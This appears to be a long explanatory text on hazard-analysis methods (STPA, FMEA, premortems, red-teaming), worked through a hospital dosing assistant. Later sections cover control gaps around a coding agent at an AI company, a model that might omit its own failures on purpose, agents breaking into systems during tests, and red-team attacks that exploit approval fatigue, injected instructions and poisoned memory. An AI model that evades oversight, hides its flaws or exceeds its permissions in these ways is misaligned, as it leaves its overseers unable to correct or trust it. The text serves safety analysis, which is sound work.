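The fourth step is to find out why a controller might give an unsafe command or fail to give a necessary one. Suppose the hospital has added an alert for patients whose kidney function gets worse. At 10:00 the assistant proposes a full dose based on yesterday's test, and the pharmacist approves it five minutes later. At 10:20 the laboratory reports that the patient's kidney function worsened overnight.

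The alert appears within a minute, as its specification requires, next to the proposal it concerns. But approved proposals move to a second page of the pharmacist's screen, and the pharmacist is busy with new proposals on the first page. The nurse gives the dose at 11:00, and the pharmacist doesn't see the alert until noon.

An FMEA team would probably ask whether the alert could fail to appear, appear for the wrong patient, or appear late. None of these happened under the specification, which measures lateness from the laboratory's report. But the patient needs the pharmacist to see the alert before the nurse gives the dose. A careful HAZOP team might find this problem by applying "late" to the flow of alerts, if its drawing included that flow.

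An STPA team would find this by asking what the pharmacist needs to stop a dose after approving it. One thing the pharmacist needs is a command to cancel the dose, which the system doesn't have. Even if the pharmacist had seen the alert at 10:21, the only way to stop the dose would have been to telephone the ward and hope that somebody answered.

The hospital could have the alert automatically suspend the order and notify the nurse. Some patients would then wait for drugs they could safely receive. Delayed treatment is the hospital's other hazard, so the team would have to analyse the suspension as a new command.

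### Thomas's procedure for the fourth step

People who used STPA complained that the fourth step felt improvised compared with the third. Thomas responded with a more formal procedure, in which the team writes out four versions of each unsafe control action, covering the different parts of the control loop where the trouble could lie. Suppose the hospital has now given the pharmacist a button that stops an order, and the unsafe control action is that the pharmacist does not press it when a new test result has made the dose unsafe. The four versions would be:

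1. The pharmacist has correct information about the new result but doesn't stop the order.
2. The result has made the dose unsafe, but the pharmacist's information doesn't show this in time.
3. The pharmacist stops the order, but the instruction never reaches the order list.
4. The instruction reaches the order list, but the nurse gives the dose anyway, perhaps from a copy printed earlier.

The late alert is an example of the second. Before looking for specific causes, the team can consider broad remedies, such as giving the nurse the same information as the pharmacist. It then asks what could cause each version, with or without a broken part, and looks for more specific remedies.

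In the first version, for instance, the pharmacist may wrongly believe that the nurse has also seen the alert. Thomas advises finding out how such a belief could arise, because otherwise the team won't know how to prevent it. The team can ask people who know the system, which took under 15 minutes on one real project. A slower but more thorough method is to go through the controller's responsibilities, beliefs, interpretation of information and decision rules one at a time.

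The causes can include other safety features. In the workshop by Thomas and colleagues, a Google engineer responds to an outage by ordering the system to return to an earlier version of its software. The system receives the order but rejects it, because a built-in check stops it from overwriting an emergency repair that another engineer has made by hand. The outage continues as a result, even though both features are sensible on their own.

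Thomas reports that his procedure makes results more consistent, reduces repetition and works better for very complex systems. But it has more rules and takes longer to teach, and he says it's unclear whether the analysis itself takes longer. A reviewer can easily see if one of the four versions is missing, but it's much harder to tell whether the causes under each version are complete, and Thomas's own lists of common causes are open-ended.

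### A coding agent inside an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026) combines STPA with two related methods to study the coding agent at a generic AI company. STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) checks an early description of a system for missing responsibilities, commands and feedback. FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) identifies how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to harm even when every control works as designed.

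For STECA, the researchers used companies' published safety frameworks and existing laws to describe how such a company governs its models. Where these sources left something out, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents are fairly detailed about monitoring, code review and access controls, and most of the problems in these areas concern whether a control is fast or extensive enough. The documents are much vaguer about who sets the policies behind those controls.

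The researchers could find nobody named as responsible for maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a system, or reporting incidents. They also found a named role with the authority to expand the use of a model, but none with the authority to reduce it. The hospital has the same problem if its pharmacists can approve an order but not withdraw it.

These 50 gaps are in what companies publish, so they are not necessarily dangers. A company may have someone who can pause a model but not have said so. But outsiders can't check an arrangement that nobody has described, and California's SB 53 already requires companies to disclose some of this information.

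The STPA part of the study looks at why a command to stop an agent might come too late. The warning might wait in a queue before anyone sees it, or staff might see it promptly but lose time getting permission to act. The FRAM analysis also found a timing problem. The companies say their monitoring takes place after an agent finishes a session, so an accurate warning, like the hospital's alert, may still come too late because a reviewer has already accepted the agent's code.

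FRAM also produced four patterns of gradual or sudden weakening:

- Staff relax several controls for the same reasons, such as pressure to work faster. Each change is reasonable, but the safety margins shrink together.
- The company installs a new model while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- Work by the agent slowly becomes the standard against which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code independently, like the pharmacist who leans on the assistant's explanations.

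The researchers dropped two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed, and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. They were right to drop them, and reporting the decision makes the remaining four more credible. Still, they did not confirm that any of the four occurs in practice. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, and the researchers had only documents describing how people are supposed to work. The method also rests on the assumption that people and systems are doing their best, so it would miss an agent deliberately working against its controls.

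### Causes specific to AI

An analyst who knows hospitals well may not know what to ask about a language model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts about AI for each part of a control loop, covering the controller's decisions, its model of the process, the process itself, the sensors, the means of acting, and delays. It demonstrates the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

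Barrett and colleagues note that an AI system can be a controller or something people try to control. The dosing assistant is both, because it influences the pharmacist's decisions and the hospital's managers decide how staff may use it. Barrett and colleagues also describe how a series of small degradations in a control loop can add up to a loss of control without any dramatic event.

The framework covers only a simple control loop in everyday operation. It doesn't yet fully deal with groups of AI agents, systems that change their own training, or systems with no single controller, and it doesn't address alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its developers intend. Many people who worry about loss of control have these cases in mind, so for now the prompts are probably more useful to a hospital than to a company worried that its most capable model might escape.

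### Whether STPA finds more than the older methods

Leveson and Thomas claim in the *STPA Handbook* that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the traditional methods found, and many more. If that were generally true, there would be little reason to use other methods.

Much of the supporting evidence comes from people who developed STPA or teach it. Thomas lists 14 applications of his procedure for the fourth step and reports that each one revealed critical scenarios that people had overlooked. His name or MIT's appears in 11 of them. His results may still be right, but almost any second look at a system will reveal something new. For example, Shebl's second hospital team found plenty that the first had missed, although both used FMEA.

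The total also depends on what an analyst counts as one scenario. Under Thomas's procedure, a single unsafe control action leads to four general scenarios, each of which may have several causes. An FMEA team might put the same problem in one row. A fair test would give separate teams equal time and have outsiders decide which entries describe the same problem. Checking both lists against later accidents would be even better.

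Results from comparisons outside MIT are more mixed. In one controlled experiment, students applied STPA, FMEA and fault trees to three systems, including a train door controller, and the researchers counted the software safety requirements that each method produced. STPA led to a wider range of requirements but took beginners longer. The measure suits STPA, since the method already includes turning unsafe control actions into requirements.

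Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results. FMEA focused more on the architecture and its components, while STPA was better at finding the causes of hazards. One case study isn't conclusive, but this one is hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and many more scenarios. The weaker claim that STPA is particularly good at finding missing requirements and poor feedback seems well supported.

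Google's results show that STPA can find serious problems in working software. In a pilot Google described in 2021, two engineers worked part-time on an analysis for five months. According to Mylius, they found defects serious enough that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, when the causes of an outage tend to be easier to see.

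A later example is more persuasive because the analysis came before release. Google's engineers had approved the design of a program that adds road closures to Google Maps, and the program was ready for release. Thomas and colleagues report that STPA then revealed seven critical flaws in 26 hours of engineers' time. Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, a podcast episode that appears to describe the same project, explains one of them. The program compared each new list of closures with the previous list and added whatever was new. If an addition failed, the next comparison would show no difference, so the program would never try again. The road would stay open on the map, and Google Maps could direct drivers across a parade.

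This is a real flaw, and finding it before release was worth 26 hours. But the scenario begins with a failed request, so an FMEA team tracing the effects of that failure might also have found it. Neither account includes a trial of another method on the same design.

### Effort, disagreement and missing probabilities

MIT's *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a small analysis that took around 50 hours of work in total, roughly half the estimate for a hospital FMEA. Two facilitators and a programme owner met for about an hour a week for four months to study a programme that selects training material about generative AI. They considered their results accurate but not exhaustive. For some of Google's most complex systems, Falzone and Sloss put the effort at engineer-weeks per analysis.

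Finding people who can do the work may be harder. According to Holthaus, people in a two-day course struggled to decide how much detail to include in a control structure. When Google offered a three-day workshop on the whole method, only about half of those who registered came, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own systems. A hospital would probably need an experienced facilitator for its first attempt, which would add to the cost of the meeting hours.

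Another objection is that two analysts may reach different results. The coding-agent study acknowledges that others could draw a different control structure from the same documents and arrive at different hazards. It replies that the methods make such judgements open to inspection. This reply is fair but partial, because people can inspect each other's judgements and still disagree. The study did not measure how much analysts differ. Thomas says that his procedure makes results depend less on the analyst, but he gives no figures for agreement between teams.

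The hospital could reduce this problem with little effort by having two people draw the control structure separately. If one of them leaves out the ward scale, the team will find out before spending weeks on the later steps.

STPA also gives no probabilities, so a team may end up with hundreds of scenarios and no obvious place to start. Klein, one of the Google engineers in the podcast, replies that it is very hard to give an accurate probability without a large number of samples. His team therefore looks at how many ways a loss scenario could occur and, more importantly, how much it would cost to prevent. His colleague Snover says this differs from the approach at MIT, where people think of nuclear plants and expect to deal with every scenario. He doesn't think dealing with every scenario works for commercial software.

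The number of ways a failure can happen is a poor substitute for its likelihood. An order might disappear in five obscure ways and an alert arrive late in only one, but the late alert might happen every week. Ranking remedies by cost makes more sense, at least for the cheap ones. The hospital can add the patient's weight to the pharmacist's screen without knowing how often nurses enter it in pounds. Before hiring three more pharmacists to check every dose twice, though, it needs at least a rough idea of how often the problem occurs. It could get one by counting late alerts and wrong weights while the assistant runs silently.

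## Premortems, expert workshops and language models as sources of scenarios

With STPA and the older methods, a team knows where to look but still has to think of what could go wrong there. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, point out that FMEA teams often find failure modes and causes by brainstorming, and that the results become speculative when a system has no history of failure. A hospital could also skip the worksheets and diagrams and ask people, or a language model, how the dosing assistant might fail. People can produce plenty of causes this way in an hour or two, but experiments suggest they are bad at noticing what they have left out.

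### The premortem

When the leader of a planning meeting asks whether anyone sees a problem, people who do may prefer to keep quiet. The psychologist Gary Klein's premortem makes criticism the task. Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out the steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down alone every reason they can think of, including reasons they would normally hold back out of politeness.
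4. Starting with the project manager, people take turns reading out one reason each until they have shared them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Suppose five people at the hospital hold a premortem a month before the dosing assistant goes into use. The manager asks the others to imagine that a year has passed and the hospital has switched the assistant off because it harmed a child. They all spend ten minutes writing down what might have caused this. The manager goes first and admits that the launch date left no time to train the night staff. The nurse has written that the scale on the children's ward shows pounds. The pharmacist suspects that after a few months nobody was really reading the assistant's proposals. The technician blames an update to the records software, and the doctor blames junior doctors who never learned to work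 out doses themselves.

A premortem produces reasons for failure rather than full causal stories, so the team still has to trace each reason to a loss. The nurse's reason is half of the pounds-and-kilograms scenario. The team finds the other half only if someone asks how a weight in pounds could get past the pharmacist, and the pharmacist mentions that the screen doesn't show weights. But a premortem can also turn up problems like the rushed launch, which would be hard to find with an FMEA that examines the assistant's parts.

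Klein's examples also involve things that somebody already knew. In a military project to help people plan air campaigns, a team member who had been silent until the premortem said that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers knew a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. In another case, a team had talked for 90 minutes without anyone mentioning a company review that was due before they could finish their business case. The exercise seems well suited to drawing out such knowledge, but these examples don't show that it helps people foresee failures nobody in the room knows anything about.

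### The 30% claim

People who recommend premortems often say that the exercise makes a team 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Klein made this claim in 2007, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As Collins points out, the study found that people gave about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. The result therefore does not support Klein's claim that premortems help teams identify reasons "correctly".

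The study also compared an event that had certainly happened with one that might happen, so participants may have given more reasons because the event was certain rather than because they were looking back on it. If so, the leader could get the same effect by telling the team that the assistant is certain to fail next year.

An experiment with experienced planners found a smaller effect. Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, asked 64 people, with an average of 20 years in business, to write plans for two small technology companies. Each person planned ahead for one company and, for the other, imagined that six years had passed and explained how it had succeeded. They wrote 11% more statements when looking back, an average of 15.0 compared with 13.5. Two retired planning executives rated the plans on 18 questions and found no significant difference on any. They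 also scored each statement, and the looking-back plans earned more points in total but no more per statement.

The planners therefore had slightly more ideas of about the same quality. The extra ideas don't much help a company that can follow only one strategy, but they are more useful in a search for failures, where any one of them might be the one that matters. However, the planners were explaining successes, and people may behave differently when they explain a failure.

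Rollier and Turner also noticed that the half of participants who wrote most often in the past tense did better when looking back, while the other half did slightly worse. They suggest that some people had not really adopted the new point of view. This may be right, but they divided participants by what they wrote during the experiment. The past-tense group also wrote better plans when planning ahead, so its members may just have been better planners who followed instructions.

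### Confidence, ideas and action

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. According to Collins, 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The researchers attribute the premortem's effect to both treating failure as certain and focusing on the reasons for it.

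Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Imagining an event vividly tends to make it seem more likely, so a premortem could also discourage a team from pursuing a good plan. The experiment did not measure whether the students had found the plan's real weaknesses.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff comes closer to measuring that. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a fuse that would set it off near its target instead of on contact. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious problems the original planners had missed. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem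 teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the problems the original planners had missed.

This is the strongest evidence for the method, although 101 people make only about 20 such teams, about ten per technique. The study also compared the premortem with brainstorming, not with FMEA or STPA, so a hospital can't use it to decide whether to replace either.

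*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), a poster on four studies with 2,345 participants, reports less encouraging results. People who did a premortem became less overconfident, but they blamed their imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The participants were individuals predicting basketball results or setting health goals, and a team might correct some of these problems. But the assistant's supplier could easily hold a premortem and conclude that nurses will type in the wrong weight, without anyone mentioning that the supplier's own form accepts a number with no unit. The leader could ask each person for at least one cause they could remove themselves.

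*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams working on year-long projects. On average, each team found 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, yet few teams simplified their designs. The study had no comparison group, so there is no way to tell how many would have simplified them without the exercise. EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site over almost eight years and reached a favourable conclusion. Because practitioners were reviewing a technique already in use, this is better evidence that premortems are practical than that they beat the alternatives.

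### Missing branches

If the hospital's premortem produces 50 reasons for failure, neatly written up under headings, a reviewer will probably find it hard to judge how much is missing. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this kind of judgement with a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start.

*Facts vs. Fears*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), describes the experiment. One group of students saw a tree with six named branches (battery, fuel system, starting system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two more groups saw trees that lacked three of the six named branches. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch they saw.

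Students who saw the full tree put about 8 failures in 100 under "all other problems" and another 39 under the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students who saw the tree without those three branches should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems". They put only about twice as many there as the first group did, so they wrongly assigned roughly 30 failures in 100 to the three systems still shown.

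In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail at all. The researchers then repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were.

The experiment concerned one familiar machine, and participants estimated percentages rather than looking for gaps. Still, it is a good reason for the hospital to have a reviewer write a separate list before seeing the finished one, and then compare the two, rather than ask whether the finished list looks complete.

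Whether that works may depend on why people overlook missing branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) examined three explanations. People may fail to think of causes that aren't in front of them (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Writing a list first should help with availability and credibility, but reducing ambiguity takes clearer headings.

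How an analyst divides up a list of problems also affects how common they seem. People attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. A team that splits "wrong weight" into "wrong unit" and "out-of-date weight" may therefore start to see weights as a bigger problem without having learned anything. Google's STPA team, which looks at how many ways a loss could occur, would need to watch for this.

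Adding detail under each branch made little difference. People could judge how troublesome a branch would be from its name alone. The hospital should therefore add a brief heading such as "translation" even if nobody has time to work out the scenario, because a reviewer will then at least consider it.

### Expert workshops

AI companies' safety frameworks mention expert workshops. In a typical threat workshop, specialists study a description of the system and discuss who might misuse it, how it might get out of control and what the consequences would be. Unlike a premortem, a workshop can include people who had no part in the project, such as a biologist or a former burglar.

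Shell, the oil company, is often used to show what expert scenarios can do. According to Rollier and Turner, Pierre Wack, who described the company's scenario work, claimed that its 1973 scenarios let managers anticipate that year's oil crisis sooner than their competitors did. The claim has some support in a history of the industry, which reports that Shell had been campaigning before the crisis for governments to agree to share oil supplies. But people remember the scenarios that turn out to be right, and some were bound to be right when so many companies were writing several each. By 1983, almost half of the thousand largest American companies used scenarios in their planning.

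Experts can also be much too sure of their judgements. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the right answer, and none did. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the errors had been independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. Engineers who share textbooks and methods will often be wrong in the same direction, so asking seven of them may add less information than it seems to.

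Experts can also overestimate risks that are easy to imagine. An engineer who explains all the unlikely ways that nuclear waste could escape from a salt bed may leave the audience more worried than before, because each way is now easy to imagine. Similarly, after a day spent discussing a spectacular attack, workshop members may rate it above a dull fault in a weight field that could hurt somebody every month. It seems sensible to use the workshop to collect scenarios and leave the estimates until someone has checked the steps and looked for data.

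### The security mindset

Computer security experts ask how somebody could make a design fail. Yudkowsky, in *AI safety mindset*, recommends the same habit to people who design AI systems. He illustrates it with a remark by the security expert Bruce Schneier about a liquid containing a code unique to its owner, who is supposed to paint it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's idea was to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police.

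Few people are good at imagining how their own designs could fail. Philip Zimmermann, who later created the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher as a student and thought that no intelligence agency could break it. Years later he found the same cipher in introductory textbooks, as an easy code-breaking exercise. Yudkowsky says that a programmer who makes this mistake imagines an attacker who looks at the scrambled message and gives up. He recommends assuming that any scheme is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack, and showing it to outsiders who have no reason to want it to work.

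Yudkowsky also explains why this is harder than ordinary engineering. An engineer building a bridge has to find one design that stays up, but the designer of a secure system has to find one that resists every attack within an opponent's reach. A hundred failed attacks make it more plausible that a design is secure but don't prove it. He expects something similar with a very capable AI system, because it will search for the best way to meet its stated goal, and the designer has to be right about every option it could find.

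His example is the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that an AI system would do science and make art if its goal were to improve its compression of the data it receives. Compression means finding a shorter description of the same data, which a scientific law can provide. But the system could get a far higher score by arranging to receive a long string of zeros in encrypted form, which looks random, and then the key, which lets the system compress the string to almost nothing. An analyst could have found this without building anything by asking what would score highest, rather than what good things the goal might encourage.

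For the dosing assistant, the security mindset would mean asking who could benefit by changing what the model reads. If patients fill in a form before admission and the form becomes part of their notes, a patient who wants more of a painkiller could overstate their usual dose. The five people at the premortem might not have thought of this, since they were all imagining honest mistakes.

Yudkowsky also recommends fixing strange failures that look harmless, because a clever opponent may be able to combine several of them. Some companies once sent automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. The man who had registered it received the replies and returned messages, including bank statements. An organisation can't investigate every oddity as thoroughly as this advice suggests, and the hospital wouldn't have enough staff to do so. The advice makes most sense for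 systems that face a determined attacker or could do irreversible harm. It is based on experience and argument, and Yudkowsky offers no experiment comparing people trained in this way with people who used a checklist.

### A premortem on AI-enabled terrorism

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" of a major AI-assisted terrorist attack. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, co-author Stephen Casper says they wanted to help prevent such an attack or, if one happened, to better inform the discussion afterwards so that it would not happen again.

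The team in Klein's exercise belongs to a single project and can change its own plan, whereas the Harvard researchers are outsiders writing for companies and governments. They also define the failure exactly, as a terrorist incident above the thresholds in California's SB 53 (50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage), so a regulator would already recognise the event they imagine.

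They work back from this event to the kind of model that would probably be involved and the safeguards that could have prevented its use. Casper expects it to be either a poorly protected model that a company runs on its own computers or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. A company can monitor and restrict a model it runs itself in several ways, but far fewer safeguards work on an open-weight model. This analysis is specific enough to affect policy and doesn't require the researchers to publish instructions for an attack.

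The choice of event also limits what a premortem can find. In the same year, AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests, with no terrorist involved. A premortem about terrorism won't explain those incidents, and one about accidental harm would need a different starting point. Casper also predicts that something like the imagined attack will eventually happen. In Klein's method, the leader tells the group to assume the failure is certain, but nobody has to believe it. Readers of a published premortem should separate the assumption from the forecast, because a well-told story about an attack isn't evidence that the attack is likely.

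### Language models as analysts

A language model can list possible failures in seconds. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Diemert and Weber had an analyst discuss three increasingly complex versions of a simple system with it (*Can Large Language Models Assist in Hazard Analysis?*, 2023). They assessed its answers and concluded that it might be useful as an assistant to a human analyst. In the same year, Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT to carry out STPA on an automatic braking system and a system that manages demand for electricity (*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*). They found it too unreliable to use without human intervention, though they thought a carefully designed collaboration could do better than human experts. Instructions written for STPA improved the results, but general advice on how to phrase a request made no significant difference.

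Those results are now mostly of historical interest, since models have improved a lot since 2023. The division of labour still seems right, because some parts of a hazard analysis are repetitive and others depend on local facts. The control structure for the dosing assistant contains nine commands, such as approving a dose or cancelling a drug, and each can be unsafe in four ways, which gives 36 cases. If every case produced one unsafe control action, Thomas's procedure would turn them into 144 general scenarios. People get tired and skip some of these, but a model can draft them all in a few minutes.

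But the drafts are reliable only if the control structure is accurate. Most hospital software probably shows the pharmacist the patient's weight, so a model that isn't told what this screen shows may well describe it as showing the weight too. All 144 scenarios would then start from the wrong description, and the document would look thorough but omit the pounds-and-kilograms failure.

Younus and colleagues, who reviewed the use of AI in FMEA in November 2025, add that AI methods often lack transparency and are hard to interpret in terms of the engineering problem. They see promise in combining these methods with an ontology, a formal description of a system's parts, functions and the relations between them that software can check automatically. For example, if the ontology requires every measurement to have a unit, the software would flag the assistant's weight field. Someone has to write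 that rule first, but it then applies to every field in the hospital.

### Judging a model's list

Counting how many of the experts' failures a model's list includes leaves out both the new failures the model finds and the time it takes to read the list. Suppose a hospital's experts list 50 failures and a model lists 200, of which 40 match the experts' list. The model has found 80% of the experts' failures. Suppose the experts then accept 20 of the other 160 entries as real failures they had missed and reject 140, or 70% of the model's list, as wrong or trivial. At three minutes per entry, reading the whole list takes ten hours.

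The 80% is also hard to interpret because the experts' list isn't definitive. Shebl's two hospital teams each listed 50 failures but had only 17 in common, so by the same measure each team found just 34% of the other's failures. A model that scored 34% against one team's list would seem to have done poorly, but it would have done as well as another group of professionals.

A third thing to measure is how the list affects the people who read it. The missing-branches experiment did not involve AI, but it suggests that a long, fluent draft will make a team less likely to look for failures outside it. Even an accurate draft could leave the hospital worse off if the team would have found the ward scale without it. The hospital can reduce this risk with almost no extra effort by holding its premortem before anyone opens the model's list.

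### Blind spots in common

Two lists that overlap only partly can at least give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If Shebl's second team was as good at finding the failures that the first team had missed as the ones it had listed, then its own 50 were about 34% of all the failures there were:

total ≈ 50 ÷ 0.34 = 50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147

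The teams listed 83 different failures between them, so about 64 would remain unlisted. The estimate is crude, partly because the teams worked in different hospitals. It also assumes that the second team's chance of finding a failure didn't depend on whether the first team had found it. In practice, both teams are more likely to find the obvious failures, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

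Now suppose the hospital asks two copies of the same language model for 50 failures each and finds that 45 are on both lists. This agreement is mostly evidence of how similar the copies are, because they had the same training and will tend to list the same failures. The same formula would still give a total of about 56, which makes the search look almost finished because the two lists already contain 55 different failures.

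The problem is worse when a model analyses its own possible failures. Suppose the dosing assistant sometimes mistakes a sister's dose for the patient's because it misreads a certain style of note. If the hospital gives sample notes to another copy of the model and asks what could go wrong, that copy may misread them in the same way and report nothing. A model from another company would be better, though it has probably learned from much of the same public text. A company that uses its most capable model to analyse that model's own failures must also consider that it might leave some out on purpose.

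People share blind spots too, as the mechanics and the embankment engineers showed. But a nurse and a language model probably share fewer of them than two copies of a model do, and the nurse can go and look at the scale. The hospital could also test its AI analyst on unpublished reports of incidents from its own wards, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. It would describe each process to the model as it stood before the incident, then count how many of the failures appeared on the model's list. It could compare the result with that of Shebl's human teams, who missed the failures in nine of 22 such reports.

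## Red-teaming a working system

Red-teaming is an attempt to find a working system's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Someone has to run a language model to learn whether it will, for example, take a relative's dose from a note. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to military war games in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". Computer security specialists borrowed it for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a particular building or network, but its meaning in AI is less settled.

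Red-teaming usually comes after the other methods because it requires at least a working prototype, preferably one that has stopped changing, whereas a team can do an FMEA on a drawing. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red-teaming, told IEEE Spectrum that if the system keeps changing, "we're just chasing the past". But waiting also makes some flaws harder to fix. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), by Microsoft's red team, describes some of its recommended remedies, such as making AI agents prove their identity to each other, as architectural decisions that are difficult to add later. A red team that first sees a product a week before release may find a flaw when there is no time left to redesign the product.

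### Running an exercise

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team works. By October 2024, the team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. It starts by choosing a harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it, much like an analyst drawing a fault tree. The choice depends on what the system can do and where people will use it. A model can do far more damage summarising patient records than helping someone write a story. Testing a small model for a certain attack wastes time if the model lacks the ability that the attack depends on.

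The team then decides whether to imitate an attacker or an ordinary user. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it, yet most research assumes an attacker. In some operations, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as people who were grieving or considering self-harm.

The team often repeats a probe many times because a model can respond differently to identical requests. To test an image generator for gender bias, it asked for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. It sent each request 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 50.

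The team records each finding in a form close to a failure scenario, listing the system tested, the person the team imitated, the steps to reproduce the result, the weakness and the possible harm.

Next, someone has to grade the results. Another model can decide whether an answer contains hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found this less reliable in fields such as medicine, where they needed specialists. Even a specialist can't tell from one bad answer how often the model would give it, or why. Testers also choose requests that they expect to cause trouble, so if the model fails on 30 of their 200 requests, that doesn't mean it will fail on 15% of ordinary ones.

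At Microsoft, the red team only finds problems, and the product teams fix them. The red team may then test again, since a fix can create a new problem. Someone should also compare each finding with the existing hazard analysis. If the finding matches a scenario in the analysis, it shows that a scenario previously considered plausible can happen. If it matches none, the analysts need to work out why they missed it and what else they may have missed for the same reason.

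### Confirmation and discovery

Red-teaming is worth doing even when it only confirms scenarios that people had already imagined, because developers tend to take a demonstration more seriously than a row in a worksheet. It adds much more to the earlier methods when it reveals failures that nobody had imagined, but there is surprisingly little evidence on how often this happens.

In April 2025, Microsoft published a list of ways that AI agents could fail. According to its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, the list came from a failure mode and effects analysis of existing agents and ones the company expected in the future. Microsoft's red team then spent a year testing agents in use, and the company revised the list in June 2026. Microsoft reports that the results confirmed some predictions, disproved others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated.

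The testers most consistently exploited the approval step, in which a person is supposed to check what an agent is about to do. Some reviewers grew tired of approving requests. In other cases, no single action seemed to need a review, although the combined result did. This weakness was on the first list, and so were two other common problems, malicious instructions in outside content and false entries in an agent's long-term memory. Several of the most important failures were therefore anticipated without a year of testing.

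The revision added seven categories, but they don't amount to seven discoveries:

- Three concern technology that spread or changed after the first list, namely agents that operate a computer through its screen, standard protocols for connecting models to other software, and public collections of add-ons for agents.
- Two seem to be finer divisions of problems already on the list. One is redirecting an agent's goal without taking full control of it, and the other is an agent exaggerating its permissions to another agent.
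- The remaining two look more like real discoveries. In one, material from early in a long session biases the agent's later decisions, although no single step looks wrong. In the other, an agent reveals how it works internally. That is mostly an embarrassment for a simple chatbot, but it made many of the most damaging attacks on agents possible.

This sorting is rough, and Microsoft doesn't publish counts or say which predictions turned out to be false, so an outsider can't calculate a rate of discovery. A company could easily calculate its own by dating its list of scenarios before the exercise and marking each finding as listed or unlisted. Some of the testers should work without seeing the list.

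### Automated auditing

Human testers can hold only so many conversations, so Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that has one AI model probe another. A researcher writes a "seed", a few sentences that describe a situation and what to look for. For example, a seed might test whether a model will endorse a bad idea when the user claims to be an expert. An "auditor" model plays the user and makes up any documents or software the situation needs. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A "judge" model scores each transcript on 36 scales, such as deception and self-preservation, and the researcher reads the transcripts that look most interesting.

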